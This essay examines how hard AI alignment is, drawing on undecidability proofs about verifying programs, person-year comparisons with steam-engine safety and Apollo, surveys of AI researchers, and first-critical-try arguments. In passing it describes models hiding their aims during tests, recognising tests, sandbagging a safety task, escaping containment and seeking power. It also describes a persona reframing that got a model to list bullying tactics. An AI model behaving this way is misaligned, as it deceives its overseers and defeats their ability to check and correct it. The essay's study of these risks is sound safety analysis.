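Some computer scientists would set q close to one. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky distinguishes two meanings of "impossible". It can mean that someone has a mathematical proof from stated assumptions, or "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky said that he had only ever meant the second. Not seeing a way to solve the problem is a reason to choose a large b, but only a proof would justify a q near one.

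Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, wants to prove that controlling advanced AI is impossible. He complains that nobody has checked whether this problem can be solved, though computer scientists normally do so before they invest in a problem. He defines the problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He considers only what he regards as the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for future work. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe. He accepts that some simple programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, can be fully controlled.

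Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, first asks what an AI system is supposed to be aligned to. Nobody can observe intentions directly, and he argues that if people work out what a user intended only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm unintended. Values are also a difficult target because people disagree about them, they change over time, and widely used AI systems may change them further. This objection is serious for attempts to align AI with human values in general. It has less force against a narrow aim such as preventing a model from disabling its own monitoring, which people can specify in advance without agreeing on ethics. Großmann grants that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions.

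His other objection applies even when the target is fixed. He argues that nobody can generally guarantee that a complex system will meet its target in every situation it might face, because there are computational limits on what can be checked. Even simple properties of common kinds of neural network are NP-complete to verify, so every known method can take impractically long as the network grows. For systems that can carry out any computation, many such questions are undecidable, which means that no method can answer all of them correctly, however long it runs.

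The second limit is easier to understand from an example. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it may run. A program counts as safe if it never opens a certain safe. No gatekeeper can clear every safe program without also clearing some unsafe ones, and the proof is short:

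1. Take any gatekeeper that never clears an unsafe program.
2. Write a program that submits its own code to this gatekeeper and waits. If the gatekeeper clears it, the program opens the safe. Otherwise it does nothing.
3. The gatekeeper cannot clear this program, because the program would then open the safe and the clearance would have been a mistake.
4. So the clearance never comes, the safe stays shut, and the program is in fact safe.
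5. The gatekeeper has therefore failed to clear a safe program. Someone could improve it to handle this one, but the same trick would work against the improved version.

The difficulty also arises without any trick. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify it, which mathematicians have failed to do for centuries.

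Alan Turing proved the underlying result in the 1930s, and Rice's theorem of 1953 extends it to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the unverifiability of AI behaviour as a consequence of Rice's theorem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to alignment on the grounds that safety depends on what a system does, not on how its code is written.

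Real computers have limited memory and time, so someone could in principle check a program by running it through every possible state, but this does not help much in practice. Pérez-Acle proves that for programs limited to a fixed number of steps, a checker that is always right must sometimes run for about as long as the program itself.

### Building one system instead of judging them all

The verification theorems concern a judge that has to be right about every possible program, but an AI developer needs only one adequate system and can choose its design. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky similarly argued that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind, which one counterexample would refute. He observed that humans are minds too, and some are nice. He still thought that probably nobody would solve the problem in time.

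*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, then proposes a way round the result. The proposal is to start with components that provably have the right property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. In one design, a judge program inspects each answer from an AI model, and the system replaces any answer the judge rejects with a harmless standard reply. As long as the model and the judge always finish running, the system never gives an answer that the judge would reject.

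This avoids the theorem but leaves most of the practical problem unsolved. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that cannot determine whether a new economic policy will raise the deficit cannot detect a flattering answer about it. Developers also don't build today's models from parts that they have proved to be aligned. They can't test every input instead, because there are more possible inputs of just 300 bits, or about forty characters of text, than atoms in the observable universe.

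Engineers already use a more modest version of the idea. The eBPF verifier, which controls what extra code may run in the core of an operating system, accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some that are safe. Applying this approach to AI would make systems less useful, and nobody knows how capable a system could be and still pass such a check.

Programs that a safety test misjudges may be rare enough to ignore. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random short programs, and 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for eight steps wrongly passed 30% of the unsafe ones. A test of 128 steps wrongly passed none of those whose true status he could establish. He concludes that the obstacle is programs designed to defeat the test, rather than typical ones. This is only partly reassuring, because a system that hides its aims during tests is more like a program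 designed to defeat them than a random one.

Some impossibility theorems concern conflicts between goals rather than verification. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but when they posed as someone who expected such treatment from a coworker, it listed tactics to watch for, which a bully could also use. They then proved that, in a simple model, the conflict between helping defenders and not helping attackers is unavoidable. A defender and an attacker play a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and both can read an AI's advice. In almost all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can easily work out the attacker's. So if the AI always tells the defender enough to play perfectly, the attacker can play perfectly too.

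The proof assumes that the AI can't tell the attacker from the defender, and that it gives the defender everything she needs. Developers can remove the first condition by vetting users, or the second by accepting less helpful advice. In a related model where the players lack information rather than computing ability, Mattsson and colleagues found a game in which revealing only some of the facts gives the defender the full benefit and the attacker none. The theorem is about misuse more than about what an AI system is trying to do, but it shows how developers can use such results to find the assumption they would lose least by dropping.

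Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019 that it would be "not necessarily that damning" to learn that no general method exists for making an aligned version of an arbitrarily sophisticated AI. People might still manage it almost all the time, he said, and he would want to know how large the remaining gap was. He was also aiming only to align the next generation of systems, not to find a permanent guarantee.

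Yampolskiy replies in effect that there is no such thing as partial safety when human existence is at stake. Großmann, who is concerned with social harms as well as takeover, argues that rare failures add up. For example, a system that fails once per million uses will fail a thousand times if people use it a billion times. How much this matters depends on the failure, because society can absorb and correct a thousand bad answers, but a single successful takeover would be final. Rare failures are therefore most worrying if one lapse by one copy of a system could lead to catastrophe, and much less worrying if a takeover would require many copies to fail together unnoticed.

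So q differs between versions of the problem. For a procedure that certifies any AI system, q is 1, because such a procedure has been proven impossible. The same proofs barely raise q for making the next model trustworthy enough to help with research. For superintelligence they leave q uncertain, because one well-chosen design could still work, but we could not rely on a universal check to find it.

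Christiano thought that even proof that current methods must fail would leave some hope, because developers do not want to build something that destroys them, and the clearer the case against a method, the more people could act on it. He would be nearly as pessimistic as MIRI only if the problem were impossible to solve and nobody could ever make a better case for that than MIRI already had.

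## Is alignment more like steam-engine safety, the Apollo programme or P versus NP?

The impossibility proofs are weak evidence of how hard it would be to align one well-chosen superintelligence. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted a diagram on Twitter that shows how hard alignment might be along a line with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP, open since 1971, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) Curves above the line show how widely opinions differ. Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher, notes in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) that the curve for Anthropic is highest between steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near impossible.

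Olah also suggested how to plan research without knowing where on the line alignment falls. According to Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, researchers would start with the easier scenarios and move to progressively harder ones, so that each advance raises the chance of a good outcome. Martin turned Olah's line into the ten-level scale of difficulty.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had made a similar point that March. It places the difficulty of building safe advanced AI anywhere "from very easy to impossible" and divides the range into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as human and AI feedback are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they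 are, so they should not build one. Anthropic expects safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario. It also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

When a reader asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was, Olah replied that its staff's views averaged out close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", because there was little evidence either way. Two and a half years later, his colleague Hubinger still held a view close to the Anthropic curve. He thought alignment could well be as hard as Apollo and that researchers had seen little evidence against this. He somewhat doubted that it was as hard as P versus NP, but thought it could come close.

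### Counting person-years

It is unclear what the labels measure, and two commenters on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* read them differently. One took "steam engine" to mean that present methods of training and testing, or similar ones, would keep working all the way to superintelligence. The other thought the scale measured total effort of any kind, and said one could crudely relabel the line "# person-hours".

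Dearnaley also quantifies effort. He had Claude Opus 4.5 search the historical record and make Fermi estimates, which are rough totals built by multiplying and adding guesses. His figures for alignment combine several such estimates from Claude and ChatGPT.

| Problem | Work counted | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | Safety work only, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | All work in the US, plus foreign work it built on, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
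| P versus NP | Work so far, since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment | Work so far, since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

Boiler inspectors account for most of the steam-engine total, at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years in Claude's estimate. The rest is 100 to 300 for early inventors, 500 to 1,200 for the science of thermodynamics, and 2,000 to 8,000 for testing materials, improving safety valves and writing engineering codes. These parts add up to between 12,600 and 29,500, so the lower end of the total is a little too high. A bigger problem is that the note on inspectors reads "500–1,500 inspectors × 45 years", which comes to between 22,500 and 67,500 person-years. The estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 makes sense only if there were far fewer inspectors for much of that time.

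NASA's Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programmes account for 3.2 to 3.6 million person-years of the rocketry total, while the early pioneers, the German V-2 programme and American work before NASA come to roughly 100,000. Dearnaley puts the cost of Apollo at about $200 billion in today's money, roughly a hundred times what philanthropists are likely to give to AI safety in 2026.

For alignment, Dearnaley started from McAleese's headcount and asked the models to allow for the people it leaves out. Given the headcount and further research, Claude produced ranges of 4,500 to 12,000 and 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, while ChatGPT produced 9,000 to 23,000 and 12,000 to 26,000. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the gap, which came mostly from how much each model scaled up McAleese's numbers. In a footnote, he considers whether one of them was deliberately doing a bad job on a safety-related task.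 He then took the lowest and highest figures from all the estimates and added some work on how neural networks learn, to get a range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. The 3,000 to 4,000 that McAleese's figures imply is near or below the bottom of that range.

### How far each field had got after the same effort

We can't tell from these totals how hard alignment is, because nobody knows how much work remains. Dearnaley finds the date by which each older field had received as much work as alignment has had, and asks whether alignment is ahead of or behind where that field was then.

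| Work done (person-years) | Steam-engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870. Engineers had improved the safety valve, and inspections had been running for about a decade. Between 75% and 88% of the work remained. | About 1945. V-2 rockets had flown 200 miles. |
| 10,000 | 1880–1890. The work was close to done. | About 1950. German engineers in the US had test-fired captured V-2s and were starting on an improved design. |
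| 27,000 | 1895 or later. The work was done or almost done. | About 1954. An American successor to the V-2 had also flown 200 miles. NASA was four years away. |

He thinks alignment is probably behind steam-engine safety at the same stage. Only someone who uses the lowest estimate of past work and is optimistic about progress could say that alignment has reached the equivalent of 1870, with the outline of a solution becoming clear. On the two higher estimates, alignment would have to be nearly finished to match steam-engine safety, and he thinks very few people in the field would say it is. So he expects alignment to take more work than steam-engine safety did.

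Counting research separately from inspection supports this conclusion. Excluding the inspectors' work, steam-engine safety took between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years. Alignment has probably already had about as many person-years of work, mostly from researchers, and it remains unsolved.

The comparison with rocketry is weaker because it relies partly on share prices, which are poor evidence about alignment. Dearnaley feels that alignment is further along than rocketry was in 1954, partly because stock-market investors are betting heavily that companies can build human-level AI and control it, and nobody was making a comparable bet on space travel then. But AI companies can make money for years from models that are safe enough to sell, without anyone knowing how to align a superintelligence.

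The method also relies on people's judgement more than the history of rocketry justifies. Dearnaley writes that in 1954 most informed observers would have predicted that a crewed Moon landing was decades or generations away. It happened fifteen years later, after the US government had enormously increased the effort. If experts could be so wrong about a machine with testable parts and a clear goal, a researcher's sense of how far alignment has come deserves little weight. Researchers could also overestimate their progress, because a model that hides its aims may look like a success, unlike a rocket that misses the Moon.

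### Is alignment 10% done?

Dearnaley concludes that alignment will probably take more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo, unless it depends on a conceptual breakthrough that nobody has made. He puts progress so far at "about 10%, maybe 20% if you discount grunt-work". By grunt-work he means painstaking checking like that done by boiler inspectors. He calls the estimate a gut feeling, though he supports it with a long survey of recent research. He is more confident that the figure is below 40%.

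If alignment is 10% done, its total size follows from the work so far:

3,600 ÷ 0.10 = 36,000 person-years

27,000 ÷ 0.10 = 270,000 person-years

The bottom of this range is slightly above Dearnaley's highest figure for steam-engine safety, and the top is about a thirteenth of the figure for rocketry. His midpoint of 10,000 for past work would make the total 100,000. This is not independent evidence that alignment lies between steam-engine safety and rocketry, because the 10% estimate and the placement of alignment between them both come from the same judgement about how well research is going. If alignment were as large as Apollo, the same past work would be between 0.1% and 0.8% of the total.

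Hubinger gives a reason to think that 10% may be too high. He argues that the misaligned behaviour researchers had studied by November 2025 was the easy kind. The models stated their intentions in their written reasoning, hid their misconduct poorly and behaved badly in invented scenarios, where researchers could catch them. Researchers had not yet had to oversee a model whose work was too complex for people to check. Companies had also done little training on long-term goals in the real world, such as running a business. That training worries him most because it could reward a model for gathering resources and power. If most of the difficulty lies in these later problems, researchers may have finished a good part of the easy work but little of the rest.

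The comparison is also uneven, because the steam-engine figure counts only the people who made engines safer, whereas the rocketry figure covers everything from fuel to spacesuits. Dearnaley explains that safety is hard to separate from the rest of rocketry, and that he wanted the labels to be far apart. Counting only safety work in rocketry, or all work on steam engines, would bring the two closer together. The second option would also fit Olah's label better, which is "steam engine" and not "steam-engine safety".

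A person-year in 1850 also produced less research than one does today. Scientists now share results faster, have better tools and can run many alignment experiments cheaply. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a modern person-year is worth five Victorian ones. Then 10,000 person-years on alignment would equal 50,000 Victorian ones, well over the 15,000 to 30,000 that steam-engine safety took. So adjusting for productivity makes alignment look harder by comparison. Dearnaley replies that his 10% figure rests mostly on progress in the past five years, so it already reflects modern productivity. That helps his projection of the field's future progress, but it doesn't correct the comparison with the nineteenth century.

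### What five more years would add

Dearnaley assumes that AI will become dangerous enough to need a solution in 5 to 20 years, and he would like to have one within five. To estimate how far the field might get, he combines his 10% estimate with a growth rate of about 20% a year, close to McAleese's.

If one unit is the work the field does in a year at its present size, a field that has always grown by 20% a year has done about 5.5 units so far. If that growth continues, it will do another 8.2 units over the next five years, for a total of 13.7, which is 2.5 times the work done so far. If each person-year brings the same amount of progress, a field that is 10% of the way to a solution now would be 25% of the way there in five years.

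If growth instead jumped to 50% a year, the field would have 7.6 times as many people after five years, but most of them would have arrived near the end. Over those five years the field would add 16.3 units, for a total of 21.8, or 4 times the present amount, so 10% would become 40%. Dearnaley calculated the 20% and 50% growth cases, and the other rows in the table use the same method.

| Growth per year | Staff after five years | Total work after five years | If 10% done now | If 20% done now |
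|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 times | 1.9 times | 19% | 38% |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 7.6 times | 4.0 times | 40% | 80% |
| 100% | 32 times | 9.2 times | 92% | finished |

Faster growth makes little difference at first. If the field stopped growing, it would be only six percentage points further from finishing after five years, because the present staff alone would nearly double the total work done. Even if the field doubled in size every year, it would not quite finish in five years from a 10% start. Growth matters much more over longer periods. From the same start, the field would finish in about twelve and a half years at 20% growth, compared with seven and a half at 50%. By this reckoning, expanding the field now would help a great deal if the deadline is ten years away, but wouldn't be enough if it is five.

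The projection depends almost entirely on the guess of 10%. If the true figure is 2%, growth of 50% a year would bring it to only 8% in five years. The projection doesn't depend on how many person-years the field has had, so the disagreement between Claude and ChatGPT doesn't affect it.

Talk of percentages also assumes that partial progress counts. In Cotton-Barratt's model, which treats a problem as unsolved until the whole effort is complete, the same growth gives a chance of success instead. Suppose that alignment has had 10,000 person-years of work, that the most it could need is 3.5 million, as rocketry did, and that every doubling in between is equally likely to finish the job. Multiplying the total by 2.5 then gives a 16% chance of solving the problem within five years, and multiplying it by 4 gives 24%:

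ln 2.5 ÷ ln 350 = 0.92 ÷ 5.86 = 16%

ln 4 ÷ ln 350 = 1.39 ÷ 5.86 = 24%

These chances would be lower if alignment might be harder than Apollo or impossible. On either approach, the field would probably not finish in five years, even with growth of 50% a year. Finishing the work would not guarantee safety either, because even a problem no harder than the steam engine could be fatal if developers rush or get no second chance.

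### Why P versus NP does not fit the scale

Olah's line puts P versus NP to the right of Apollo, which would be wrong if the line measured labour alone. Mathematicians have put only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP, around a thousandth of the work that went into rocketry. Dearnaley estimates that it will need 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, about the same as steam-engine safety and roughly a hundredth of Apollo, though he calls this a very arbitrary guess.

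Money could not easily speed up work on P versus NP, however. Few people are able to work on the problem, and fewer want to. Mathematicians have also proved that three broad families of argument cannot settle it, which rules out the obvious approaches. Those who hope to make progress mostly develop new, related areas of mathematics. NASA could hire more engineers because it had a design and could divide the work into parts, but a government that hired 100,000 people to solve P versus NP would have no comparable list of tasks to give them.

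As Dearnaley says, the scale measures the amount of work up to Apollo, and beyond that it measures how far a problem depends on a new idea that money and staff can't reliably produce. His person-year figures are useful for comparing alignment with steam-engine safety and, less reliably, with Apollo. They can't show whether alignment is like P versus NP, because the amount of work done so far would be much the same either way.

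He argues that two beliefs support seeing alignment as that kind of problem. The first is that much of the present work on language models won't carry over to superintelligence, or may even make people overconfident. The second is that a solution needs an abstract advance that very few people are working on, or that nobody has thought of yet. In that case, most of the person-years spent so far would have contributed little, and "10% done" would be far too high an estimate.

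Dearnaley doubts this because safety work in other fields rarely depends on a single discovery. Engineers usually add precautions, study failures and fix weak points until the risk is low enough. He expects alignment to resemble nuclear or aviation safety more than cryptography, where one hard idea can matter a lot. But he accepts that some basic science may be missing. Nobody could have made aircraft safe without understanding how air flows, and steam engineers needed most of thermodynamics. Aviation and nuclear engineers also don't usually face a machine that looks for ways around their precautions, which is the possibility that worries people most about superintelligence.

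The usual argument for a missing idea is that methods which work on weaker systems will stop working once a system can outthink its designers. Dearnaley replies that a way of motivating someone can work even if they understand it. He knows, for example, that evolution uses hormones such as oxytocin to make people care about their families, and thinks he might have found ways to resist their effects, but he is content to go along with them. But evolution favours whatever spreads a person's genes, and Dearnaley admits that he is only "weakly aligned" to that end, although he cares about many of the things that used to serve it. A superintelligence as loosely attached to human interests could be a disaster. Dearnaley accepts that developers would have to do better than evolution did, and that nobody has tested whether simple methods would work on a system far cleverer than people.

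The ten-level scale shows the change more clearly because it ranks techniques instead of labour. According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, work at the three easiest levels resembles ordinary debugging and testing with higher stakes. Up to level 7, researchers can still learn what they need by experimenting on systems they can contain, even if those systems are dangerous. From level 8, experiments are useless or too risky, so the theory has to come first. This boundary falls roughly between Apollo and P versus NP on Olah's line. Dearnaley's calculations give a fair idea of what a larger field could do up to level 7. From level 8, most new researchers would have to look for the theory, and doubling their number might not help them find it any sooner.

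## Is alignment harder than machine learning?

Counts of person-years can't show whether alignment depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. We can also judge its difficulty by comparing it with machine learning, the most closely related field, which uses the same computers and many of the same people. AI Impacts has asked more than a thousand AI researchers to make roughly this comparison.

### What AI researchers think

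According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace led its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), her team wrote to people who had published the year before at any of six leading venues and offered them $50 each. The team received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. Each person saw only some of the questions, and about 1,300 answered those on alignment.

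These respondents first read a passage by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for a leading textbook on AI. Russell argues that the goal people give a powerful system may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. He also argues that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it succeed. If its goal leaves out something people care about, the system may push that thing to an extreme, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Grace's team then asked, "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" They also asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today.

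| Compared with other problems in AI | How hard? | How valuable to work on today? |
|---|---|---|
| Much more | 21% | 9% |
| More | 36% | 22% |
| The same | 30% | 39% |
| Less | 10% | 22% |
| Much less | 3% | 8% |

In the survey, 57% of respondents thought alignment was harder than other AI problems, and only 13% thought it was easier. Although 54% considered it very important or among the most important problems in the field, about as many respondents called it less valuable to work on now (30%) as more valuable (31%). The team didn't ask why. Some respondents may have thought that effort on a very hard problem achieves little. Others may have expected to have plenty of time, since the survey's combined forecast reached a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task only in 2047.

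In the peer-reviewed paper on the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that answers in 2022 showed the same pattern, and that respondents in both years rated the problem harder than those in 2016 had. Grace's team ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about that round, doesn't give the answers on difficulty, but it reports that researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%. Scher, the MIRI researcher, told TVW that researchers see about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but the survey question also covered loss of power without extinction.

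### How much these answers are worth

Many respondents had probably not studied the problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts, mostly academics, how well they knew certain terms. A third had at most heard of "the AI alignment problem". The same was true of 58% for "scalable oversight" (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check) and 63% for "instrumental convergence" (the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gain resources). Instrumental convergence makes up half of Russell's passage, so many people in AI Impacts' survey may have first read about it only minutes before judging how hard the problem is.

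But people can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the textbook term for fitting a model to its training data, which most machine learning researchers do as part of their work. Field's sample was also small. About 10% of the people he invited replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

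Respondents who have thought more about AI risk tend to be more worried. Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. Studying the subject might make people more worried, or worried people might choose to study it. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people.

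It is also unclear who is missing from the sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. In 2023, industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Portfolio reports that the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented again in 2024 because they now publish less. Their staff have the most experience of trying to align the strongest models.

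AI researchers aren't necessarily good at forecasting either. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture three years later. One result doesn't meet that description, but it suggests that 22 years was much too long. The forecasts also depended heavily on the wording of the question. The date by which researchers gave AI an even chance moved from 2047 to 2116 when they were asked about AI doing every occupation rather than every task.

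Even if every respondent judged correctly, the question would only rank alignment's difficulty against that of other AI problems. The survey didn't define "hard" or specify which problems to compare alignment with. A respondent could have compared it with recognising speech, which AI already did well, or with building human-level AI. A problem harder than most in AI might take as much work as making steam engines safe, or as much as the Apollo programme. The survey does show that most AI researchers didn't see alignment as a routine problem that their field would solve in the course of its other work.

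### How machine learning advanced

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train neural networks with several layers. The method works out how much each connection contributed to an error, then adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce it. Within a few years, researchers at Bell Labs were using it to read handwritten digits. But neural networks remained a minority interest until 2012, when Hinton and two of his students won a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Their program, AlexNet, had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Large language models followed after OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

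It took 26 years to get from a working version of backpropagation to AlexNet, the result that the rest of the field accepted as proof. AlexNet still used backpropagation, with some useful improvements to the network. The larger change was that its creators had 1.2 million labelled photographs and could train on graphics chips made for video games. Language models needed even more data, but developers no longer had to pay people to label it, because the next word in any text serves as the right answer.

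Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms the least. But the gaps between the inputs were fairly small, and opinions varied widely. So many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question. If the answers are roughly right, more researchers without more computing power would have helped machine learning only moderately.

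Shared tests, known as benchmarks, also sped up the field. The organisers of the photograph contest scored every program on pictures that were not in its training data. Anyone with a new idea could soon find out whether it beat the old ones, even without understanding why it worked. This let thousands of people work separately and adopt whichever methods scored best.

### What alignment can borrow

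Alignment already shares most of these advantages. Its researchers can rent the same chips, use the same training methods and run experiments on real language models, which didn't exist when the field began. They can also collect labelled data wherever people can judge an answer. But for the hardest part of the problem, they lack a quick score that everyone trusts.

One reason is that somebody has to supply the right answers. Ordinary people could say whether a photograph showed a dog, but even experts can't judge some of an AI system's answers, such as the one about the budget deficit.

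Benchmarks also usually measure average performance, while the worst fears about alignment concern rare failures. AlexNet was a breakthrough with a 15% error rate. An AI system that could cause a catastrophe might need a failure rate below one in a million. If each test has the same independent chance p of exposing a failure, the chance that n tests in a row find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than p, testers need enough clean results to bring this down to 5%:

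(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

For a rate of one in a million, that means about three million tests without a failure. This number is within reach because AI systems can now write and grade tests. But the calculation works only if the tests resemble the situations in which a failure would matter, and nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over.

The third obstacle is that a model may act differently when it is being tested. Machine learning researchers hold back some of their data for testing and assume that a program will do about as well on new cases. This works for programs that classify photographs, because they act the same way whether or not they are being scored. A language model might recognise a test and change its behaviour, and its score would then be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

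Researchers can get a trustworthy score for part of the problem by deliberately training a hidden flaw into a model and checking whether other people's methods find it. They know the right answer because they planted the flaw. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one a model developed on its own, so this score is less reliable than a count of the dogs an image classifier misidentifies.

Machine learning's slow progress before 2012 is therefore only slightly reassuring about alignment. Alignment research may have been slow before language models for a similar reason, since it had little to experiment on. If so, its early record is weak evidence that the problem is hard, and only the few years since then are useful for judging its difficulty. But machine learning sped up once computing became cheap and data became plentiful, and alignment research already has both. If it stalls now,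 cheaper chips alone are unlikely to get it moving again.

Choosing machine learning as the comparison also relies on hindsight. During the 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules, but these never led to general AI. Someone in 1986 could not easily have known which approach would succeed, and alignment's future could resemble either. The 26 years neural networks needed would also be far too long if dangerous systems are five or ten years away.

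### The first critical try

Machine learning researchers could afford to be wrong. When a network mistook a leopard for a dog, nobody was hurt, and the team could change something and run it again. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that alignment will not allow this when it matters most. His argument about the first critical try runs roughly as follows:

1. People can survive and correct the failures of AI systems that are too weak to take over.
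2. At some point, developers will run a system that is strong enough.
3. They will have tested their alignment methods only on weaker systems.
4. Some of those methods will fail on the stronger one, because it can do things that the weaker ones couldn't, such as reliably recognising tests or escaping containment.
5. After that failure, people will be unable to correct it.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, but some researchers reject the argument earlier. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers fears of an unstoppable takeover overblown and told TVW that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger. In Field's survey, 35% of the experts agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, which would make every failure correctable. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), agreement with this claim averaged 2.93 among academics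 and 1.29 among safety researchers, though only about ten safety researchers took part.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a related argument in the same year. If people can see problems and fix them through repeated attempts, ordinary engineering will probably succeed, so most of the danger lies in cases where that process breaks down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repeated attempts have an 80% chance of working and would leave a 5% risk of catastrophe. In the other 20% of cases, the risk is 75%:

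risk where repeated attempts work = 0.80 × 5% = 4%

risk where they don't = 0.20 × 75% = 15%

Nearly four fifths of the total risk then comes from the less likely case. That would be a good reason for researchers to concentrate on that case, but it isn't evidence that it is likely. People sometimes use Wentworth's argument to show that trial and error will fail, but Wentworth assumes a chance of failure and works out what follows.

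Wentworth also pointed out that trial and error can fail even without a sudden takeover, because people don't notice what is wrong. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, and the design works. Nobody thinks to ask whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. More attempts would not reveal the problem, because the generator passes every test.

### Could even an easy problem be fatal?

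In January 2026 Michael Dickens, a writer on AI risk, applied the idea of the first critical try to the most hopeful part of Olah's scale. His essay, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, begins with Thomas Savery, who patented a steam pump in 1698 and eventually gave up on improving it, leaving others to make the design practical. In 1769, after four years of work, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. He left out brakes, which steam pumps had never needed, and is said to have crashed the vehicle into a wall.

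Dickens asks the reader to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing that any serious mistake would be fatal. The problem is easy by later engineering standards, and a few more attempts would have solved it. With only one attempt, the builder would need to foresee a kind of fault that no earlier machine had shown. Real steam engineers had many attempts. Boiler explosions killed large numbers of people in the nineteenth century, and engineers wrote safety codes based on what they learned from the explosions.

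He describes two ways in which an easy alignment problem could still end in disaster. In one, a developer aligns a model that is not quite dangerous and then builds a much stronger one. The old methods fail in ways that a little tinkering would fix, but the new model passes its tests and escapes its restricted environment before the developer can fix them. In the other, the developer knows how to align the stronger model but skips the work for fear that a competitor will build one first. The second disaster has nothing to do with trial and error, and further alignment research would do little to prevent it.

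Dickens argues that using an aligned AI system to work on the next one would still be dangerous, because nobody has tried that method and a failure would be fatal. Even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, he estimates a 10% chance that misalignment causes human extinction. He calls this estimate off-the-cuff and doesn't show how he reached it.

A commenter replied that AI development is more continuous than the steam-engine story implies. If current approaches work, a superintelligence will probably resemble the model before it, only bigger, and developers will have trained many smaller versions first. A fatal new fault could appear at any step, but the commenter argued that to call this likely, Dickens would have to believe that such faults tend to appear even after several steps without one.

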